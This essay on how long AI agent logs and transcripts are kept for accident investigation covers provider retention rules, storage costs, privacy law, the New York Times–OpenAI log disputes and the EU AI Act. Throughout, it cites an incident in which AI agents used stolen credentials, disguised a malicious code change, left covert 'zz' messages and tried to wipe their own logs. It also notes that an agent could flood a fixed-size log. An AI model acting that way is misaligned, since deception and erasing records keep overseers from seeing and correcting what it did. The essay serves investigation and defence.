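On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30-day retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero data retention. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets through. Accident investigators have the same problem, since a single record often looks harmless.

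Businesses objected to the 30-day retention rule. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that companies in finance, health care and law found the models hard to use with confidential material, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. In September Anthropic announced a system that puts the monitoring records in cloud storage that the customer controls, and let eligible customers use Claude Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the system was ready. OpenAI had announced a comparable arrangement in August. The 30-day rule still applies to customers with zero data retention unless Anthropic has told them they are eligible.

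Investigators are better off if customers store the records than if nobody does, but after an accident they may have to request them from the company that caused the harm.

Businesses that keep their own logs often choose longer windows. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* recommends keeping such logs ready for analysis for 90 to 180 days, then storing them for longer. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced that Microsoft would also raise the standard retention of its own audit logs from 90 to 180 days.

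### Keeping some records longer than others

A company that can't keep everything for a year has to decide what to give up. It can save everything for a very short time. US federal agencies, for example, had to keep full copies of their network traffic for 72 hours, and Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) points out that nobody was likely to detect a breach that quickly. A short, complete record suits failures that people notice at once, such as an agent that makes a computer unusable. But it misses nearly all of an incubation period, and on 20 July 2026 a 72-hour window would have contained none of the four signs.

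Another approach is to set the retention period by risk. A vendor might keep runs for a year if the agent can spend money or run commands, and for 30 days otherwise. This depends on people judging the risk correctly. The agent that left a file on OpenAI's server on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet, a task few people would have classed as high-risk. Sorting by tool would probably have worked better than sorting by task, because agents with very different tasks all used the same package server, but someone would first have had to consider that server dangerous.

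Random sampling doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of risk. If a company keeps a share *p* of its runs, the chance of saving at least one of *n* similar runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A 1% sample would almost certainly have included some of the roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board, and on average 12 of them. But it would almost certainly have missed the run that produced the note of 12 May, because sampling is likely to miss the first occurrence of a behaviour even if it catches later ones. The company should also sample whole runs, because a 1% sample of individual steps would leave fragments that nobody could put in order.

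Summaries take up very little space, but whoever writes them decides what matters before the outcome is known. The Hugging Face investigation shows the danger. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and had given the change an innocuous description. According to METR, the AI agent that summarised the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved it. The investigators could correct both accounts because they had the transcript. If OpenAI had kept only summaries, the errors might have gone uncorrected.

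Finally, a company can overwrite its records continuously but save those from around the time of a trigger, such as a security alarm, an outage or a complaint. A car's event data recorder holds only the last few seconds of measurements such as speed and braking, and saves them if the car crashes. A company could similarly hold 30 days of its agents' activity and move the relevant part to long-term storage after a trigger. The 30 days would then only have to cover the time until the first trigger, which is usually shorter than the time until somebody understands what went wrong.

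The dates from 2026 show that the choice of trigger affects which records are saved. If the first security alarm, on 27 June, had saved the previous 30 days, the saved period would have begun on 28 May, two days after a team saw the message board. If someone on that team had been able to save the last 30 days of server files and transcripts at the time of the sighting, the file of 8 May would have been safe. The signs from June and July were recent enough to survive until 20 July anyway, so with that save, all four signs would have remained under a 30-day window. Giving every employee a simple way to suspend deletion may preserve more than keeping records for an extra month.

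This design fails to save precursors that don't set off a trigger. A car's recorder saves nothing when a driver drifts across the centre line and steers back in time. Likewise, if the caterer's agent buys flour with a blank allergen field and the flour happens to be safe, no alarm goes off, nobody complains, and the order is overwritten along with the rest. Such cases are often the earliest warnings, and investigators also need them for comparison. Saving a random sample of records alongside the triggered ones will capture some of these precursors if they are common. If they are rare, the only protection is to keep every record for a long time.

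Agents may also interfere with a log that overwrites itself. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to force container resets to wipe their recent activity, though METR found no sign that they succeeded during the period it studied. An agent could also fill a fixed-size log with junk entries until the older ones are overwritten. It is safer to keep entries for a set number of days, rather than up to a set size, and to copy the log to storage that the agent can't reach.

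### What storage costs

The amount of data stored is the number of runs per day, times the tokens per run, times the bytes per token, times the retention window in days. Suppose the caterer's vendor grows until its agents make 10,000 runs a day. Each run takes 500 steps and produces a million tokens of new text, at four bytes per token, and the vendor keeps everything for a year. The estimate below assumes a storage price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month. Actual prices depend on the provider and on how quickly the customer needs to retrieve the data.

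| What the log contains | Data on file | Storage cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Each new piece of text, once | 14.6 terabytes | $3,500 |
| The same text and 500 screenshots per run | 380 terabytes | $91,000 |
| The agent's full context, repeated at every step | 3,660 terabytes | $880,000 |

At the lowest of these costs, the vendor would pay about a tenth of a cent to keep one run for a year. Extending the window from 30 days to a year would cost roughly $3,200 a year, so storage costs alone would be a weak reason to refuse. An AI provider with a thousand times as many runs would pay about $3.5 million a year for the same log, which is a large sum but far less than it would spend on running the models. A vendor that wanted to save money would do better to cut screenshots than text, and might keep screenshots for only 30 days unless something triggered a longer period.

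Making data quick to search costs extra, because the software has to load and index it. At an assumed $2 per gigabyte, indexing all the text would cost about $29,000 a year, eight times as much as storing it. The vendor could instead index only the times, identifiers and version numbers, which would cost about $3,700 at a kilobyte per step. An investigator could use that index to find the right run, then fetch its full text from cheaper storage.

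### What it costs to read the records

METR's investigators used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI supplied free, to analyze roughly 1,300 transcripts. That is about $300 per transcript. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, they would take up 26 gigabytes and cost about $6 a year to store at the price assumed above. The analysis therefore cost more than 60,000 times as much as a year's storage.

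The ratio is so large partly because the credits also paid for experiments and for AI agents that directed other AI agents. Together, these agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Reading every transcript once, at an assumed $2 per million tokens, would have cost about $13,000, which is still roughly 2,000 times the price of storing the transcripts for a year.

Under the same assumption, having a model read every run once would cost the vendor $20,000 a day, while storing a year's worth of runs would cost about $10 a day. No vendor of this kind would pay $20,000 a day. If a simple filter picked out 2% of the runs, about the share that Anthropic's first pass selected in its search of old transcripts, the daily cost of reading would fall to $400, plus the cost of the filter.

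High reading costs are a good reason to make records easy to narrow down, but not to delete them, since a company pays these costs only when it decides to look. The copy of OpenAI's package server that METR's investigators worked with contained about 20 million files and directories. Because the agents had started nearly all their messages with "zz", a plain text search reduced these to 1.2 million entries. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher then checked the rest and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. Most records have no such marker, so the company has to add trace identifiers, versions and accurate times itself.

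### Engineers, security and staff

Staff time will probably cost the vendor more than storage. Someone has to notice when a log stops arriving, fix the collection when a tool changes its log format, and fetch old records for investigators. If this takes half the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, the vendor spends $100,000 a year on it, nearly 30 times the cost of storing the text.

US federal agencies have found logging difficult. A 2021 rule required them to keep logs for 30 months, 12 of them in active storage, according to Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*. Elastic, which sells software for handling logs, lists high storage costs among the agencies' problems. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that 20 of 23 agencies missed the August 2023 deadline for the third level of that rule. Government auditors heard that too few staff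 and technical trouble with logging were among the obstacles to handling cyber incidents. The agencies' experience is a reason not to rely too much on the cheapest line of the estimate above, which covers only text from agents. Logs from thousands of computers and networks are far bulkier, and many older systems produce them in awkward formats.

An intruder could steal any saved prompt, so keeping prompts longer requires better protection, apart from any limits set by privacy law. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the prompts it retains under the June rule. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Building and checking such controls costs money. Customers who choose to hold the data themselves take on part of the expense. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s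 Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they pay their cloud provider to store the data, read and write it, and move it out.

### Choosing what to keep

The White House budget office withdrew the 2021 rule in May 2026. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, Vought (2026) told agencies that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most of them. The replacement distinguishes searchable logs, which analysts can use immediately, from retrievable logs, which must first be prepared, for example by moving them out of an archive. Agencies must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Six months of searchable logs, counted back from 20 July, would have covered every sign of the Hugging Face incident since April.

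CISA followed on 20 August with its Logging Reference Architecture, a guide to meeting these requirements. It's written for civilian federal agencies, though CISA also encourages operators of critical infrastructure to use it. Barmettler (2026) describes the guide's method in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*. An agency should first decide what it wants its logs to achieve, then work out which data that requires, how the data will travel, who may see it, and how to check that it all works. For AI systems, the data includes user prompts, system prompts, outputs, the agent's decisions and actions, and the model's lineage (where it came from).

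The caterer's vendor could start by asking, "What allergen information did the agent have when it placed this order?" To answer that, the vendor needs the supplier's listing, the instructions and the reasoning trace. It could keep order numbers and version numbers searchable for six months and the full texts retrievable for a year. CISA's guide has a third category, immutable storage, for records that may serve as evidence. The vendor could copy a run's records there as soon as it received a complaint of illness.

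Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* lists the guide's examples of logs that exist but are useless, which include data that arrives too late, lacks important details or has unreliable timestamps, and summaries that prove inadequate in an investigation. CISA also warns against storing logs only in the software that analyses them, because that software may remove details as it loads the data. Output from AI tools counts as derived data, and agencies should preserve its link to the original record. A vendor that already traces a few random outputs each month could include some from eleven months ago to check that its older logs still work.

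Managers who build for the government's scoring system can fall short of its basic requirement. Barmettler, whose company sells help with these rules, points out that an agency can reach the "Advanced" level with only three months of searchable logs, although the requirement is six.

Choosing records by the questions they can help answer also has the same weakness as the draft ISO and IEC standard, since people plan only for the risks they have thought of. CISA's guide is mainly about catching intruders, so an engineer who follows it closely will save logins and network addresses but may discard a supplier's product listing. For agents that work mostly in text, the vendor's best course is to keep the full text of every run for at least a year, where privacy law allows, and to be selective about what costs more, such as screenshots, search indexes and the time people spend reading the results.

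## Privacy, confidentiality and legal exposure

Keeping the full text of every run for a year would cost the caterer's vendor a few thousand dollars, but much of the risk would fall on other people. A school's food orders may name pupils with allergies. People tell chatbots far more than that when they ask about a relative's illness, draft wedding vows or work out household budgets. Lawyers and doctors also use products built on the same models for their clients' and patients' affairs.

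Stored conversations can leak. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The database held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats. Courts can also demand logs, and a company can use them in ways its customers didn't expect, such as training its next model.

People may say less if they know that somebody is keeping a record, and someone who hides a symptom from a chatbot will get worse advice. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. The size of any such effect on AI users is unknown, because reading an encyclopedia under state surveillance differs from talking to a chatbot whose owner keeps logs in case of accidents.

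### "In case of a future incident" as a purpose

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, covers any log that someone could connect with a living person. The UK kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU. Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Storage limitation means the company may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as those purposes require. The right to erasure lets people have their data deleted on several grounds, for instance when the company no longer needs it.

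"In case of a future incident" is a weak purpose for keeping records because it could justify keeping anything for ever. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls and messages for six months to two years, in case the police needed them. The court objected partly because the directive covered people with no connection to any crime. That case concerned a legal mandate rather than a company's own logs, but a regulator could object to an AI provider's indefinite archive on similar grounds.

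A narrower purpose is more likely to satisfy a regulator. If the vendor wrote "to find the causes of unsafe food purchases reported within twelve months", a regulator could see which data is necessary (the instructions, the listing and the order) and when it will be deleted. The vendor would probably rely on its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires it to show a real need and weigh that need against the interests of the people the data is about. The GDPR doesn't set a fixed retention period, so the vendor would have to justify the twelve months. If it had tracked how old its records were when they proved useful, it would have evidence for its choice.

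Health data is harder to justify keeping because a company needs an additional ground, such as explicit consent or a legal claim. The vendor would do well to record that an order had to be free of nuts without naming the pupil. If it handles the data only on the caterer's behalf, it must generally delete or return the data when the contract ends, even if the logs might help an investigator.

One exception to the right to erasure covers data that somebody needs for a legal claim. Once the pupil had fallen ill, the vendor could refuse to delete the flour order. Before then a lawsuit was only a possibility, which a regulator would probably not accept as a need. Someone who needs data for a claim can also require a company to keep it after the company no longer needs it. The pupil's family could have used this right against the AI provider, but they would have had only thirty days to find out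 that the provider existed.

### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. Other publishers brought similar cases. ChatGPT's logs might show how often it reproduced articles, but OpenAI was removing chats within 30 days if users had deleted them or used the "temporary" setting.

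In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop these deletions. According to her *Order* (Wang, 2025), the magistrate judge refused at first, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not told her whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May she ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested their deletion or a privacy law required it.

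The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without zero data retention, according to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* by OpenAI's chief operating officer (Lightcap, 2025). It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, the Edu version for universities, and API customers with zero data retention. The burden therefore fell mainly on individuals and smaller firms, who had the least power to negotiate better terms.

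In its formal objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) disputed the publishers' theory that people who use ChatGPT to get round a paywall are more likely to delete the chat afterwards. It argued that the publishers had no evidence for this and could look for their articles in the tens of billions of chats it already kept. It added that compliance would take months of engineering and break its promises to users, who felt freer when they controlled what it stored. The complaint about missing evidence was fair but a little circular, because testing the theory requires keeping some deleted chats to compare with the surviving ones. The court ordered a sampling exercise on the lost data. A later motion by the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) describes the result, which is blacked out in the public copy.

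The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted data on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue saving chats from accounts linked to several dozen listed web domains, most of which look like news sites. The exception for Europe removed a conflict with the GDPR, whose exemption for legal duties covers duties under EU or member state law but not an American judge's order. Lightcap says that only a small, audited legal and security team can access the remaining data.

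A second dispute concerned chats that OpenAI had kept in the normal way. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million, and OpenAI proposed 20 million. OpenAI then offered to search that sample for relevant chats rather than hand over all of it. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. OpenAI (2025) objected in December that disclosure on this scale was disproportionate to the needs of the case.

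On 5 January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he found Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. He pointed to the reduced sample size, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that limits what the parties may do with evidence. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls. According to National Law Review, Stein found that case different because ChatGPT's users had submitted their words voluntarily.

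The sample of 20 million chats, though small beside tens of billions, probably includes at least one chat from a large share of regular users. If OpenAI held 20 billion chats and chose the sample at random, each chat had a one in 1,000 chance of selection. Someone with 500 chats would then have a 39% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup>) of having at least one in the sample. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary on the ruling, expresses doubt that anonymising whole chats can protect people who have no stake in the case.

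In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of chats after the Times sued, and that it kept deleting some after the order of May 2025. More than a million conversations chosen for the sample were gone by the time OpenAI produced it, and OpenAI substituted others. The publishers also write that OpenAI took no steps to comply with the order. That is hard to reconcile with the agreement they signed in October 2025, which refers to separate data tables that OpenAI created in response to the order, though those tables may have been incomplete. OpenAI answered that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history"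 and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that, as of 2 November, the court had not yet ruled on the main question in the lawsuit, whether copyright law's "fair use" rule allows OpenAI to train on the articles. The case has already shown that a company can't restrict its logs to their intended purpose. People who asked ChatGPT about a divorce or a rash could have their chats used as evidence in a dispute over newspaper articles, though they had no part in it. A log kept for accident investigators would be open to the same demands.

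### Zero data retention

Zero data retention gave customers the most reliable protection from the order, because OpenAI could not hand over data it had never stored. Providers offer it to approved business customers, not to people with personal accounts. At OpenAI it covers only certain API services, so a business should check that each one it uses is included. Robinson (2026) notes in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the exceptions vary by provider and service. Legal duties to store data are a common exception, and others cover suspected child abuse images and Anthropic's most capable models. Robinson also notes that the US Justice Department now wants prosecutors to ask whether a company's choice of zero data retention was reasonable.

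Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may be impossible without the provider's data. They suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. Such rules would do little to prevent accidents, because a respectable organisation, such as a school caterer, would pass almost any check.

How much investigators lose depends on what the vendor, as the provider's customer, logged itself. If it logged everything, investigators still have the prompts, outputs and tool calls. They lose the full reasoning trace if the provider doesn't share it with customers, because then nobody has a copy. They also have nothing to compare with the vendor's version of events. The provider can't search old runs to find out whether the same model has bought unlabelled food for other customers. If the vendor kept no log either, investigators might have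 only the flour and billing records.

### Anthropic's quality faults of 2025

Privacy controls can slow down a diagnosis even when the company has the records. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, one fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. That fault affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

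Users had been reporting problems since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. Its internal rules limited when engineers could read users' conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. As a result, engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed in order to find or reproduce the faults.

It is unclear how much of the delay was due to the privacy rules. Anthropic also blamed its evaluations, which failed to detect the problem, and the confusing mix of symptoms caused by three simultaneous faults. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with a routine change made that day to how the company spread requests across its servers. Linking complaints more closely to the change log could have helped without anyone reading a private chat. Anthropic promised more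 sensitive evaluations and better tools for investigating feedback while protecting privacy. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers, which gives engineers permission to look at the conversations containing them.

### Records as evidence against the company

A less respectable reason for companies to keep few records is that those records can lose them a lawsuit. In the Times case, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal as well as chat logs. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes internal messages in which the head of ChatGPT wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products. A frank note about a risk is useful to colleagues, but also to lawyers suing the company.

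Staff who learn from such cases may voice their doubts in person instead of writing them down, and some companies have made it easy to leave no record. In 2023 a US judge found that Google had failed to preserve staff chats after the games company Epic sued it. Google had let employees decide whether to save their chats, which were otherwise deleted after 24 hours.

American law punishes this sort of deletion mainly when it happens after a company knows, or should know, that the records may be relevant to a lawsuit. From then on, the company must keep them. If it then loses electronic records, a judge may order steps to offset the harm to the other side, but may tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable only if the company intended to deprive its opponent of them. A short retention period chosen years before any dispute is therefore fairly safe.

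The vendor's interest in keeping logs therefore differs from everybody else's. Suppose good logs would save the vendor £20,000 a year by revealing faults early, and spare schools and pupils £100,000 of harm. Suppose they would also add a 2% chance each year of losing an extra £2 million in court, an average cost of £40,000 a year. The vendor would then be £20,000 a year better off without the logs, although its customers would be much worse off. Most of the £40,000 wouldn't be a loss to society, because it would go to people the vendor had harmed.

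Keeping records can also reduce a company's legal exposure. A log may show that a customer ignored a warning or that another company's software failed. Tesla argued that the data from the Florida crash helped its defence, but that argument would have been more convincing if the company had produced the data at the start.

### Safe harbours and legal privilege

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from certain penalties if they meet set conditions, such as reporting a fault promptly. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends trialling safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. It also recommends that governments specify which data developers must preserve. The two proposals belong together because a safe harbour for reports does little if the company has already deleted the logs behind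 them.

A regulator can promise not to fine a company, but it can't normally stop an injured person from suing. A safe harbour broad enough to block such lawsuits would protect a candid vendor but leave the pupil's family unable to sue for compensation. A 2005 American law strikes a compromise in medicine. It largely protects a hospital's analysis of its own errors if the hospital prepares it for a recognised patient safety organisation, but it doesn't protect the patient's original medical record. A similar law for AI could keep the vendor's near-miss report out of court while leaving the order, the instructions and the change log available to the family. Staff could then speculate freely about causes without hiding what happened.

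This would still not remove the incentive to delete the original logs, so it would work only alongside a duty to keep them. Companies might also label ordinary engineering notes as safety analysis to protect them. Nobody has yet tested such an arrangement on AI developers, and medicine's experience may not apply to an industry with so few firms.

Legal privilege already protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice, and often the work of experts whom the lawyers hire for a lawsuit. It generally doesn't protect the underlying facts or logs that already existed. For example, a vendor could not make its existing change log privileged by emailing it to a lawyer.

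Privilege can also make investigations worse. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty people who deal with security breaches. They found that lawyers often told forensic firms to leave out recommendations, restricted who in the company could see the findings, and sometimes discouraged a written report. These habits protect the company in court but prevent its engineers from learning what to fix. Privilege suits advice about liability, but it is a poor choice for accident findings in general because its protection depends on few people reading them.

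### Keeping evidence while exposing less

The mildest technical protection is a pseudonym. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing logs with anonymised user and session identifiers. If the vendor's software replaces the kitchen manager's email address with the same code each time, an investigator can still see that one account placed a series of orders. The code has to depend on a secret key, because plain hashes of some identifiers can be reversed by trying every possible input. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that tries a billion a second would find the right one within ten seconds.

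People can be identified from what they write, even when a good pseudonym replaces their name. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one of the users, a widow in Georgia, from her searches. A long conversation with a chatbot usually reveals more about a person than a list of searches.

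Redaction removes names, addresses and other details from the text itself, but software can miss some of them or remove too much. If 20 million chats contain five personal details each and a tool catches 99% of them, a million details remain. OpenAI removed too much in December 2025, when it produced the 20 million chats for the publishers with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per chat. It had modified the AI tool that made them to remove more. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January, but the News Plaintiffs say that it still hid some of their own names and web domains, which hampered their searches.

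A redaction tool may remove the detail that would show investigators what caused an accident. A filter that deletes medical terms, for example, would turn "nothing with nuts, we have an allergy" into an ordinary order for flour. It helps to replace details with consistent labels, such as "Person A" and "a food allergy", and to keep the original elsewhere for a while. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest including redacted logs in the incident report and giving fuller ones to investigators who need them.

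Restricting access to a few approved people, as Anthropic does with the prompts it retains, leaves the evidence intact. It keeps out curious staff, but a thief who takes over an approved account can still see everything, as can a court that orders disclosure. It also slows down the people trying to fix a fault, as Anthropic's engineers found. Allowing urgent access, with a review afterwards, could shorten the delay.

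The vendor could go further and encrypt the full text so that it can't read the logs on its own. It would split the key into two shares, keep one and give the other to an outside auditor, who would release it only after a trigger such as a report of illness. Suppose the key is 1011. The software picks a random first share, 0110, and makes the second by writing 1 wherever the key and the first share differ and 0 wherever they match, which gives 1101. Combining the two shares in the same way restores 1011. Either share alone is compatible with every possible key, so it reveals nothing about the real one. A real key has far more digits, and using a separate key for each run would let investigators open the flour order without opening anybody else's.

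Sealed storage preserves the complete record, and the vendor can still delete it by destroying the key. But a court can order both key holders to cooperate, and the evidence is lost if the auditor loses its half of the key. The larger drawback is that nobody can search sealed logs for warning signs. If the logs could be opened only after someone fell ill, they would have stayed sealed after the cook's complaint. Near misses therefore have to be grounds for opening the logs too, and the vendor needs some unsealed data to notice problems that no one reports.

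Aggregate summaries can provide some of that. Anthropic's Clio, a tool the company described in December 2024, has a model summarise each conversation without private details, groups similar summaries and shows analysts a description of each group. It discards groups below a minimum size, because a description of two or three people might identify them. The vendor could learn from such a tool that complaints about labels had risen since 24 September, but not that there had been a single odd purchase, because the minimum group size would exclude it. Summaries also can't replace the transcript, because they can be misleading, as some were in the Hugging Face investigation.

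The vendor could sensibly leave times, versions, product numbers and pseudonyms readable for a year and seal the full text after the first month. Its staff could then look for patterns and investigate new complaints quickly, while an intruder who broke in during the eleventh month could read fairly little. The vendor would still have to justify the one-year retention period to a regulator, because data protection law also applies to encrypted logs.

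### Logs from training and internal testing

Keeping records conflicts much less with privacy before a system is released to the public, because practice tasks, evaluation transcripts and notes on reward signals usually contain little about customers. Most of the signs that preceded the Hugging Face break-in were in records of this kind.

Training and evaluation records do contain some personal data. Developers may train on users' chats, staff messages name colleagues, and an agent that breaks into a real company may copy its customers' details into its own transcript. The records can also contain stolen passwords, so they need good protection and sometimes redaction. They contain trade secrets too, which is a reason to restrict access but not to delete them. A developer that keeps customers' chats for thirty days can reasonably keep its training and evaluation records for years. If it deletes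 both on the same schedule, users' privacy is a poor explanation for deleting the training and evaluation records, and fear of what a court might read in them is more likely.

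## What laws and official guidance require

An AI developer that deletes its test transcripts after thirty days probably isn't breaking any law. Most rules on AI records concern documents that describe a system, or reports that a company writes after something has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act contains the clearest duty to keep activity logs, but that duty covers only certain systems, sets a minimum retention period of six months and doesn't apply until December 2027. Recent US federal guidance goes further in some respects, but it isn't binding.

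### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act places most of its record-keeping duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applicants, assessing people's credit or helping to run a power grid. Others are part of products, such as medical devices, already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A system's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Its deployer is the organisation that uses it.

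| Article | Who | Duty | Period or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep technical documentation and quality-management records | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least 6 months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least 6 months |
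| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to national authorities | Within 15 days of learning of them; 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The first four duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The Hugging Face incident did not influence the delay, because the regulation was signed on 8 July, three days before the break-in began, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

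The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 73. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk now start in 2027, so it will probably have little effect before then. Systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without having to meet those duties.

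Article 12 leaves the contents of the log mostly open. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the wording, which requires a system to be able to record events that help identify new risks or substantial modifications, and events that help the provider and the deployer monitor it. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who checked the result.

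The recruitment tool's provider has no such list. It could log the time, the version and each applicant's score, leave out the CV the system read, and argue that this was enough. An investigator could not tell whether the model had misjudged a rejected applicant's CV or the scaffolding had cut off half of it. European and international standards should eventually narrow the choice of what to log, though the draft ISO and IEC standard also leaves much of that choice to the company.

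Articles 19 and 26 cover only the logs that a company controls, but another company may hold much of the evidence. If the recruitment tool runs on a general-purpose model, the tool's provider and the employer must each keep their own logs for six months. The model's developer is usually neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system, so these articles don't require it to store the prompts or stop it from deleting them after thirty days.

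Six months is only a minimum. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", although other laws, especially on data protection, may change that period. A company that kept logs for only six months would lose evidence of incidents it discovered later. Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August, after a six-month retention period would have ended.

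Providers must keep technical documentation twenty times as long. It must describe the training data and the changes made to the system over its life, and include test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. An investigator in 2037 could therefore find out how a provider tested a system in 2028, but might have no record of what the system did in use.

Article 73 also protects some evidence after a serious incident. The provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A vendor that rewrote an agent's instructions after an accident without first telling the authorities could break this rule. These duties don't cover near misses, because a serious incident must involve death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of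 critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

These articles wouldn't apply to the case of the pupil with the nut allergy, even if the caterer worked in the EU and the accident happened in 2028. Annex III doesn't list ordering ingredients for a kitchen, so the vendor would have no duty under these articles to log the order or report the accident. The Act classifies risk mainly by a system's intended use, but an agent used for routine work can still cause serious harm.

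### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus did not postpone these rules. Developers must document how they trained and tested each model. Developers of the most capable models must also track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

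The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into more detailed commitments. Companies may sign it or show in another way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to keep each version of a model's documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. For the most capable models, they also document the architecture, the evaluations and their results, and the safeguards, and keep track of key decisions about serious risks.

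A signatory doesn't have to keep its record of those decisions in one place, and may compile it when the AI Office asks. This saves paperwork, but it also lets records stay scattered, which kept OpenAI's teams from connecting the warning signs in 2026. A company that gathers its decisions only on request may find that it never saved some of them.

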